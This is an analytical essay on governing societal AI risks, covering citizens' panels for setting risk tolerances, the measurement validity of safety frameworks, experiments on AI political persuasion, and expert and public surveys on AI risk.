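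*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes giving the public more power over riskier uses of AI. Low-risk uses would need only consultation, such as a public hearing. Medium-risk uses would need citizens' panels and similar discussions. For high-risk uses, groups with a stake in the decision would have formal authority, including a veto. This would prevent empty consultation on the most serious questions, but it depends on finding people who can legitimately speak for each group. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have no clear method for doing so. Choosing participants by lottery avoids this problem, because they do not claim to represent a particular community.

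A commitment at level 2 would be a smaller improvement. Before a panel met, the company or regulator would publish the grounds on which it could reject a recommendation, such as that it would be illegal or that no workable test exists for it. If it then rejected the panel's limit because a rival was about to release a better model, the public could see that it had broken its own rule.

### A division of labour

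The most workable arrangement would let the public rank harms and say how much risk it will tolerate, while specialists work out how to test for those harms. Ziosi and colleagues already include affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk.

Konya and colleagues tried a similar division of labour for chatbots that answer questions about mental health. About 300 Americans discussed what they wanted such a chatbot to achieve and avoid. Seven mental health experts improved the resulting objectives, and a second group of about 300 people voted on them. The researchers kept an objective only if more than 75 per cent of voters overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic and political group supported it. The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules of behaviour for each of three types of question.

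Overall public support for the final sets of objectives was between 96 and 98 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in an earlier process that asked people to agree on a whole policy for the same subject. The researchers suspect that people agreed more easily on goals because they did not have to agree on how to reach them. An AI model scored 65 chatbot responses against the rules, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with the experts' judgements of whether the responses served the objectives.

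This is encouraging, but five of the study's seven authors also helped write the Democracy Levels paper, and the task was easier than setting a risk tolerance. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to keep a suicidal user safe, but people may disagree much more about how many lost jobs would justify delaying a medical breakthrough. The researchers acknowledge that their method looks for shared goals and does not deal with conflicting ones. A panel on societal risk would have to report where its members disagreed as well as their average answers.

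Suppose a regulator convened 150 people chosen by lottery. Specialists would describe several possible harms, including a pathogen, a cyberattack on hospitals, mass unemployment and a long decline in trust in news, and the members could add others. After hearing from people who disagreed about each harm, the members would rank the harms and say how much of each they would accept, and for which benefits. For pathogens, they might choose a probability and a number of deaths. For trust in news, they might accept a small, temporary fall but not one that left most people unable to recognise a true warning about an epidemic.

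Specialists would turn those answers into risk models, tests and capability thresholds. If they had no adequate test for trust in news, they would have to say so publicly and propose an alternative, such as monitoring after release. The harm would stay on the list in the meantime. The regulator would adopt the limits or explain why not, based on grounds it had published in advance. It could convene a new panel every two years, or earlier if models changed greatly.

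Frazier proposes a comparable arrangement for model behaviour, in which a council would choose three constitutions and a government institute would evaluate models trained on them. Companies could ignore the council's choice, but they would then be ineligible for federal contracts that required it. A government could attach the same condition to a public list of harms, which would give companies a reason to follow the list before any new law existed.

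The panel should also be able to reject the terms of the ranking exercise. Participants in 2023 cared more about oversight than about any particular category of risk. A panel might therefore say that it will accept a certain danger only if someone independent of the company does the testing. Specialists could not treat that answer as a misunderstanding of the exercise.

Specialists also can't make every technical choice alone. Suppose one version of a test misses 5 out of 100 dangerous models and wrongly delays 10 out of 100 harmless ones. A stricter version misses only 1 dangerous model but delays 30 harmless ones. Specialists can calculate those figures, but the choice between the two versions depends on how people weigh safety against delay, so the specialists should take it back to the panel.

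## Whether harms that are hard to quantify can be tested for

A public panel might decide to accept only a small, temporary fall in people's trust in elections. Specialists would then have to find out whether a new model causes a larger one. They would need to define the harm, choose an observable indicator, show that it tracks the harm, get consistent results, and establish that the model caused the harm. Political persuasion is a useful test case because researchers have studied it in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

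### Safety frameworks as measuring instruments

Social scientists often study things that nobody can observe directly. For example, they can estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending from the prisoner's criminal record and involvement with drugs. They call the link between the hidden quantity and the observable data a measurement model.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the first version of Anthropic's safety policy as a model of this kind, with catastrophic risk as the hidden quantity. The observable data included capability evaluations and red-teaming results, which Anthropic used to assign each AI model to an AI Safety Level. Higher levels required stricter safeguards.

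A policy that assigns AI models to risk levels needs to be valid, meaning that the levels reflect the real danger, and reliable, meaning that different assessors would give the same model the same level. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

Kasirzadeh found six weaknesses in the policy:

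- It considered models one at a time, so it could miss a catastrophe that several models caused together.
- It counted only harm that a model caused directly.
- Its highest safety levels had no clear upper limit.
- Anthropic gave no rigorous reason for its figures of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and they cannot try every input.
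- Nothing held the company accountable if it rated a dangerous model too low.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so her objections to particular wording may no longer apply, but the general problem remains. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues listed how to infer real-world effects from capability tests as an open problem on which researchers lack consensus. They noted that real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure. Testers also tend to examine a model in isolation, and beyond basic red-teaming they rarely recruit representative numbers of people.

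### Defining the harm and choosing an indicator

Persuasion is not harmful in itself. Doctors use it to get patients vaccinated, and foreign agents use it when they lie to voters, so testers have to say what would make AI persuasion harmful to society. It might lead voters to believe more falsehoods, help the side with the better AI win elections it would otherwise have lost, or expose people to so many skilful messages that they stop trusting any of them.

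These definitions call for different indicators. A tester would check the accuracy of people's beliefs for the first, their votes for the second and their trust for the third. Some harms would not show up in any test on individuals, such as one that measures how far a conversation changes a person's mind. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that developers could gain political power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

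The easiest way to measure persuasion is to ask people how persuasive they find a message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model. Earlier research on political communication found that the messages people rate as persuasive are rarely the ones that change minds. A company that used these ratings could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate a model's persuasiveness.

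A better method is to ask people for their views before and after they talk to a model, and to compare them with a control group. The largest experiments on AI persuasion use this design.

### The persuasion experiments

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for it, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

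On average across versions of the experiment, the AI moved opinions 9.4 points further than they moved in the control group. With the most persuasive model, instructions and training combined, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points. Participants who talked to GPT-4o shifted 41 per cent further than those who read a 200-word message it wrote. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

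The AI was most persuasive when its instructions told it to supply facts and evidence. The researchers checked 466,769 of its claims and rated 81 per cent accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive combinations of these changes, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

These results did not show whether AI persuades better than skilled people. In the June 2026 study, researchers from AISI, Oxford and two other universities ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. People again rated a policy before and after a text conversation, this time with either an AI or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers could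 win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI itself shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points. Its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

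In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus, a small sum but real money, to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

### Does a change of opinion track the harm?

These experiments have good construct validity as a measure of whether a model can change the opinions people report after a conversation. A safety test would use them to measure something else, such as a model's ability to swing an election, so researchers need evidence that a model which changes more opinions also changes more behaviour.

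In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required a name and an email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

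The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The researchers suggest this is because the AI mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, but mainly got signatures from people who already supported it.

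So a tester who ranked models by how far they shift opinions might clear the one that is best at getting supporters to act. The evidence for this is only suggestive. It covers just eight strategies, all of which raised signatures by similar amounts (between 16 and 24 points), so a moderate correlation could exist without showing up. Signing a petition is also much easier than changing one's vote.

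The gap is wider for trust. Suppose a campaign sends AI-written messages to ten million voters, who recognise them as manipulation and reject every argument. The campaign's model would score zero on a test of opinion change. But recognising the manipulation could also lower the voters' trust, because they might conclude that any stranger who writes to them about politics is probably a machine, and stop listening to real canvassers.

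### Getting consistent results

A company can compare a test result with a threshold only if repeated tests give roughly the same result. Measures of persuasion depend heavily on the details of the test. In the 2025 experiments, models instructed to supply information shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. A company with a threshold of 10 points could therefore pass or fail the same model by changing a few lines of the model's instructions.

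Later training also affects how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed to be the same size, and found the newer one 3.5 points more persuasive. They also used extra training to raise a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. If anyone can download and retrain a model, a test at release could therefore seriously underestimate how persuasive it can become.

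Studies disagree even on whether AI is more persuasive than people. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement, whereas the June 2026 study found that AI was clearly more persuasive than people. The studies used different models, issues, human competitors and instructions for the AI. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and in a typical conversation each chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words in total. The AI in the 2026 study wrote about that much in every message. Since limiting the AI's output removed its lead over debaters, the difference in length probably explains part of the disagreement.

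Both studies may have been accurate about the systems they tested. A safety threshold would require testers to agree on a standard procedure. That procedure should use the most persuasive instructions known at the time, because a propagandist would use them too. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same weakness in capability evaluations generally. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and testers may give a model less computing time or weaker tools than its later users will.

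Outsiders also need to be able to check the work. The June 2026 study was published with its data and analysis code but only 24 example conversations. AISI's policy prevents sharing the rest, partly because the conversations contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Those are good reasons, but withholding the conversations limits how far outsiders can check which claims the AI made and whether they were true.

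### From one conversation to a whole country

Even a valid and repeatable test would measure only what happens to people who have the conversation. Chen and colleagues stress that a political message has to reach voters before it can persuade them. One can estimate the effect on a population by multiplying the shift among people who have the conversation by the share of the population that has it and by the share of the effect that lasts.

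The following numbers are invented. A model shifts opinions by 10 points, a campaign gets 5 per cent of voters to talk to it, and 40 per cent of the effect remains on election day. Average opinion in the whole population moves by 0.2 points:

10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2

If the same model reached 50 per cent of voters and 80 per cent of the effect lasted, average opinion would move by 4 points:

10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 4

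The second effect is twenty times as large as the first, but the model's test score is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on that score could not distinguish between them.

Researchers have some evidence on how long the effects last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that about 57 per cent of the effect in their study remained after five weeks. In September 2026 the June study's researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 gave their opinions five to ten months after the original conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving 14 per cent. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor the effect on donations was still detectable. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

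It is therefore reasonable to assume 40 per cent for a conversation held about a month before an election. The 80 per cent example is hypothetical, since none of these studies found anything close to that figure. It might become realistic if people had many conversations that reinforced one another, which Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing.

There is less evidence on how many people a persuasive chatbot would reach. Participants in all these experiments were paid, and few voters would volunteer to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer whose own chatbot favoured one side would therefore already have the audience that a campaign would have to find. The same 10-point shift could be a minor problem if a campaign's chatbot caused it,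 but a serious one if a developer's did.

The last step is to subtract what other persuasion would have achieved. In the invented example, suppose that without AI the campaign would have spent its money on advertisements and moved average opinion by 0.15 points. The AI campaign moved it by 0.2 points, so the AI adds only 0.05. In the case with wide reach, the AI campaign moved opinion by 4 points, so if advertisements would have moved it by 1, the AI adds 3. Replacing other persuasion can also have effects besides the change in opinion. If an accurate chatbot replaces a misleading advertisement, voters may end up better informed, even though the chatbot persuades more of them.

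Chen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind using costs. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. With $1 million, a campaign could persuade 10,000 voters by ordinary methods or roughly 13,500 to 20,800 with AI, if it could get enough people to talk to the chatbot. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion because ordinary methods were much easier to expand. Their chatbots ran on model versions from October 2024 and February 2025. A more persuasive model would probably reduce the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not necessarily make voters more willing to start a conversation.

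### Attributing the harm to one model

In an experiment, researchers can identify the cause because they randomly assign who talks to the AI, but they cannot do that with a whole society. Suppose trust in elections falls by five points in the two years after a company releases a model. In the same period, the country has a recession and a disputed vote count, and four rival companies release models. Nobody could say with confidence how much of the fall the first company's model caused.

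Two of Kasirzadeh's objections apply here. Several models together could cause a harm that none would have caused alone, and a model could contribute to harm through a long chain of events, for example when AI-powered misinformation gradually weakens trust in democratic institutions. To study such cases, she suggests simulating how models interact or tracing complex chains of cause and effect. She doubts that either method could predict real events well, and warns against relying on a simulator as the only safeguard.

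A company could make it somewhat easier to attribute changes in trust to a new feature by releasing the feature in some regions before others, so that researchers could compare the regions. This would work best for large, fast effects, because people in different regions read the same websites and talk to one another, and a company is unlikely to delay a product for ten years to measure a slow decline.

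The result of a test also depends on what the model is compared with. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers compare a model's risk with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If a company compares each model only with the last one, it may find a negligible increase every time while the total risk keeps growing. Measuring trust in elections against a fixed baseline, such as the level of trust before chatbots became common, would show the total change, though not who was responsible for it.

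### What other methods can add

Human trials can measure the first number in the calculation, the shift among people who talk to the model. Estimating the others requires different kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Human trials | Whether a model changes what people say or do under controlled conditions | How many people it will affect outside the experiment, or what happens over many years |
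| Simulation and risk modelling | How a harm could develop if certain assumptions are true | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Usage data | How many people use a model, and for what | Whether they are worse off as a result |
| Incident reports | That a particular harm has happened, and often how | How common it is, or whether a gradual harm is under way |
| Structured expert judgement | A reasoned range of estimates where data are missing | Whether the experts are right |
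| Assessment of a society's capacity to cope | How badly a harm might affect a particular country | Whether a particular model will cause the harm |

Usage data would help most with estimating reach. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised statistics, but Ziosi and colleagues find that disclosure is limited overall and raises unresolved questions about privacy. Usage data also leave out downloaded models.

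Incident reports provide evidence that a harm occurs in practice, but most public databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may mainly contain events that attracted publicity. They are likely to include a fake video of a candidate but unlikely to record that people in a town slowly stopped believing the news, because that change does not happen on a particular day that someone could report.

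Risk modellers try to combine several kinds of evidence by dividing a scenario into steps, estimating each step and calculating the overall risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have applied one such method to nine cybersecurity scenarios. In cybersecurity, they can often start from known types of attack and measurable costs, but for public trust they would have to guess at many of the links between steps. Experts can make those guesses in a disciplined way, for instance by giving independent estimates with ranges and explaining their differences. Ziosi and colleagues think the limits of this method for frontier AI are still underexplored.

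These methods mainly concern the model and its use. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying the country where people will use the model. It assesses vulnerability, the background conditions that make a society easier to harm; coping capacity, the society's ability to respond just after a shock; and adaptive capacity, the policies that reduce risk over the longer term. For a biological attack, the relevant evidence might include the population's general health, the size of medical stockpiles, and rules requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

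The researchers tried the framework on Australia using public information. They identified possible improvements, such as larger stockpiles for health emergencies and better cybersecurity in government. But they had no baseline for how much resilience is enough, so they could not say whether Australia was adequately prepared. Current information was also often hard to find.

Their prototype covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, but the idea could extend to elections. A country might be vulnerable if its elections are close and many people already suspect fraud. Its coping capacity might depend on whether officials can correct a false message about polling stations within hours, and its adaptive capacity on whether it is training enough local reporters. A government could use such an assessment to decide what to strengthen. Developers would find it harder to use because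 they may release one model in a hundred countries at once and would have to choose between a threshold for the average country and one for the most fragile.

Combining the methods also combines their uncertainties. In another invented example, researchers are confident only that a model shifts opinions by 5 to 13 points, reaches between 1 and 20 per cent of voters, and has effects of which 10 to 60 per cent last. The lowest and highest results are:

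5 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.005

13 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 1.56

The highest estimate is about 300 times the lowest. A company that reported only a middle figure would make its knowledge look far more precise than it was. Ziosi and colleagues warn about this false precision, particularly when people use scores to compare very different risks.

### Thresholds without exact numbers

Supporters of testing for societal harms can reply that a decision does not always require an exact estimate, and that a test is useful if its result would change what a company does. Risk management standards, like the EU's Code of Practice, allow people to describe risks in words or on rough scales.

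A company could, for example, commit to extra safeguards once a model persuades people better than trained canvassers in a carefully designed trial. The June 2026 study suggests that leading models have already passed that point in text conversations. The company might then have to limit automated political messaging, look for covert campaigns among its users and publish figures on political use. It could do this without knowing whether the model would move national opinion by 0.2 points or by 4. The threshold would be cautious because a persuasive model may reach hardly anyone. It therefore suits fairly cheap safeguards better than a decision to cancel a release.

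Qualitative thresholds are less likely to work for a harm such as declining trust in news. If a policy forbids a "serious" decline, one assessor may take that to mean a two-point fall in a survey, while another may picture a country where nobody believes a flood warning. A company with a product to sell has a reason to prefer the second reading. Policy writers can reduce this problem by describing an example of each category and asking several independent people to classify the same cases. If five out of six agree on most cases, the category is usable, but if they split evenly, it needs to be rewritten before anyone relies on it.

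Kasirzadeh suggests seriously considering the precautionary principle for the higher safety levels until better tests exist. Under this principle, if an action might cause severe harm and scientists do not agree that it is safe, whoever wants to take it must show that it is not harmful. A developer might be able to provide strong evidence that a model is safe with respect to biological weapons, but a strict version of the rule could block every new model over trust in news, because no developer can prove what people will believe in ten years. Her proposal for gradual release is easier to apply. A company would start with a small group of users and expand only after checking the results at each stage, which would give early warning of fast effects but reveal little about slow ones.

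A framework that admits only measurable harms also gives the company little reason to fund research that would make other harms measurable, so those harms stay excluded. Research on persuasion shows that this is avoidable. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025, but researchers at AISI and several universities kept studying it. They now know far more about how long persuasion lasts, how it works and how AI compares with skilled people. Some harms may seem unmeasurable partly because nobody has yet spent much money on measuring them.

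Companies could overstate what better tests show. A company that did well on a test of how its model affects people's opinions could claim to have dealt with the risk to elections, even though the test covers neither trust nor the developer's own political influence. To prevent this, a regulator could require companies to publish, next to each result, which parts of the harm the test did not cover and what they are doing about them. For persuasion, these gaps would currently include effects on votes, the effects of repeated conversations and the trust of people who were never persuaded.

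## Whether experts and the public disagree about the risks and about who should decide

A citizens' panel would make limits on AI risk more legitimate, but it wouldn't change them much if experts and the public would set the same ones. If the two groups disagree about the limits, the choice of who decides could also change which models a company may release. Researchers and pollsters have asked both groups many questions about AI, but rarely the same ones.

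### Who should set the limits

The most direct evidence from experts is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford University. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements. Of the 166 who took part, about 125 answered the questions on who should decide. They came in similar numbers from academia, government, business and civil society. The response scale runs from -2 ("strongly disagree") through 0 (neutral) to 2 ("strongly agree").

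| Question | Answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| | Governments alone | -0.42 |
| | AI companies alone for now, governments later | -1.03 |
| | AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| Whose input should they seek? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
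| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | The people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |

The experts clearly rejected letting companies set thresholds. Their view of governments was closer to neutral, and it is weaker evidence against the British MPs' plan than it may seem, because an expert could oppose thresholds set "solely by governments" and still want ministers to make the final decision after consulting widely.

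The public scored lowest of the six sources of input, though its score was still positive. Some participants warned that ordinary people, including those most affected, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. Schuett and colleagues did not separate technical advice from views on how much harm is acceptable, so the low score could reflect doubts about the public's input on either.

They did ask whether to base risk thresholds on people's "revealed preferences", the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. The average response was -0.02, almost exactly neutral. A regulator using this method might work out the yearly chance of death that drivers tolerate and allow AI to pose a similar risk. But unlike drivers, people exposed to the dangers of AI often do not choose to take the risk.

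An expert who disliked that method might still want to ask the public directly. The questionnaire included a statement about setting thresholds by surveying experts on how much risk they find acceptable, which scored 0.63, but no matching statement about surveying the public. The neutral score is therefore weak evidence about whether the experts would accept a limit chosen by a citizens' panel.

The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second highest of the 98 statements, so the experts shared a common objection to developer-led lists. Their answers also varied by sector. Private-sector participants averaged 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, while the others averaged 1.33.

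The OECD ran a public consultation alongside the survey, but it mostly recorded the views of specialists. Only 45 people and organisations responded, all self-selected. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker, and at least three respondents had also taken part in the expert survey. Eleven recommended the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues, which few people outside the field are likely to have read.

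Representative polls are a better guide to public opinion, and their results match the experts' views on the role of companies. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 62 per cent of US voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24 per cent company-led ones. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

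Both of those organisations campaign for stricter rules, but Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) also reports strong support for outside control. In June 2026, 89 per cent of US adults favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

People can want the government to have that power without trusting it to use it well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54 per cent, and Singapore's was 81 per cent. TechRound reports that 89 per cent of people surveyed in the UK by the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, but 84 per cent feared that the government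 would put partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest.

Experts and the public therefore both seem to want someone independent of the companies involved, and neither group wants to rely on ministers alone. They may still disagree about how much say ordinary people should have. The experts ranked public input lowest, but most of these poll questions offered people a choice of institutions and did not ask whether they wanted to set limits themselves.

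### How specialists rank the risks

Specialists do not simply endorse the short lists of risks in company frameworks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. According to MIT, the panel included university professors, government policymakers, risk managers from large companies, and staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes.

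The researchers listed 24 risks, and experts rated those they knew about by dividing 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 20 points to the highest level was estimating a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally vast harm that can't be measured in money, such as the global collapse of democracy.

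The experts first assumed that nobody took any new measures against AI risks, and then that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
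| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Below the top five | More than 10% | 11% |

Concentrated power means that a few companies or other groups gain most of the control over AI and most of its benefits. Its average severity score was 0.02 points below that of weapons and cyberattacks. The confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe without new measures also overlap heavily (12 to 25 per cent for concentrated power and 15 to 28 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks). The study so gives little reason to treat either risk as clearly worse, but company frameworks set thresholds for weapons and not for concentrated power.

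The risk of inequality and unemployment ranked outside the top five for severity, but it was one of only five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent even with practical measures in place. The other four were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and environmental harm.

Part of the reason may be how the researchers defined a catastrophe. Unlike California's legislators, Saeri and colleagues counted financial losses of any kind over five years, so if two million people lost jobs paying $50,000 a year, their lost salaries would reach the threshold in a year.

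The limits for money and deaths also differ greatly in value. US regulators often value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, preventing a million deaths would be worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial limit. So an expert who thought mainly about money could predict a catastrophe where one who thought about deaths would not. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions of each level may not be equivalent across types of harm.

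They also note that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried, especially about their own field. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the ranking partly compares the opinions of different people. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, they were divided, with 27 per cent including weapons and cyberattacks and 24 per cent including concentrated power.

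A risk's high rank does not necessarily mean that developers should test for it. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on a model cannot resolve concentrated power or job losses, which call for measures such as competition policy and labour protections. For most risks, the experts gave primary responsibility for reducing the danger to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers did not ask them who should decide how much danger is acceptable.

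### Shared worries and different hopes

AI researchers who do not specialise in risk have different priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 people who had published AI research. Asked for their biggest worry, 11 per cent named malicious use, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent the effect on jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent alignment and control. A regulator seeking "the expert view" would have to decide whether to ask these researchers or the Delphi panel.

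O'Donovan and colleagues expected the researchers' concerns to differ markedly from the public's. When they compared the researchers' answers with a 2023 survey of the UK public, they found the same top three harms in both: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, while the researchers' fourth was less social contact.

The two groups differed much more about benefits. In the UK survey, 36 per cent of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 per cent of the researchers. Stanford HAI reports similar gaps in the United States, where 69 per cent of experts but 21 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for the economy. For medical care, the figures were 84 and 44 per cent.

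This gap could lead people who fear the same harms to choose different limits. Suppose a researcher and a bus driver agree that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious cyberattack. The researcher would release the model because she expects it to help cure diseases, but the driver expects no benefit and sees no reason to take the risk. Public input might therefore change how much risk a framework allows, even if the list of harms stayed the same.

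The two groups also differ over jobs. Stanford HAI reports that 64 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of experts. Later polls do not suggest that the public has become less worried. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and in May most of those polled by CBS News (2026) expected the same. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children mobilised them most and existential risk least.

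But the public also worries about deliberate misuse. In July 2025, Australians rated the use of AI to attack people and businesses as the most serious of 15 national threats, according to Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025). Misuse also ranked above social and economic harms in the 2023 US ranking exercise. So the evidence does not support a simple split in which experts fear sudden catastrophes and the public fears slow decline.

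### How much risk people say they would accept

The clearest figures on acceptable risk come from a survey of 933 Australians described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Noetel, who was also the corresponding author of the Delphi study, reports that 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

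These people seem very cautious, but a regulator could not take a threshold directly from their answers. Someone who would wait ten years to reach 0.5 per cent may still think 0.5 per cent is far too high. The comparison with aviation doesn't give a threshold either, because Noetel's figure for the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight, and AI has no obvious unit that corresponds to a flight.

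He concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, equivalent to five airliner crashes every day. That comparison converts forecasts of a possible catastrophe into a steady rate of deaths, and people may not consider the two equally bad.

Austin cites recent polls in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' thresholds survey also supported pausing in a narrower case, giving an average score of 0.83 to the statement that a company should pause if a model passes a capability threshold and the company cannot make it safe enough. Because the two groups answered questions about different kinds of pause, their answers do not show which group is more cautious.

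### Why the results are hard to compare

The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. In 2026, 64 per cent of Australians said that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits in the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, compared with 46 per cent in the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation*. The lower figure comes from a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards, so its aims are unlikely to explain the gap. The difference may arise because the Lowy Institute reported only two substantive answers, which together accounted for 98 per cent of respondents. If the other poll offered a middle option, undecided people could have chosen that instead.

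Experts and the public can also appear to disagree because they were asked different questions. A nurse might think that AI will almost certainly reduce the number of jobs, though not disastrously, and that an AI-assisted epidemic is unlikely but would be terrible. She would tell a pollster that she expects fewer jobs. On the Delphi scale, she might give the epidemic more points for catastrophe than the job losses. A reader who saw only these two answers could think they came from a member of the public who fears unemployment and an expert who fears pathogens.

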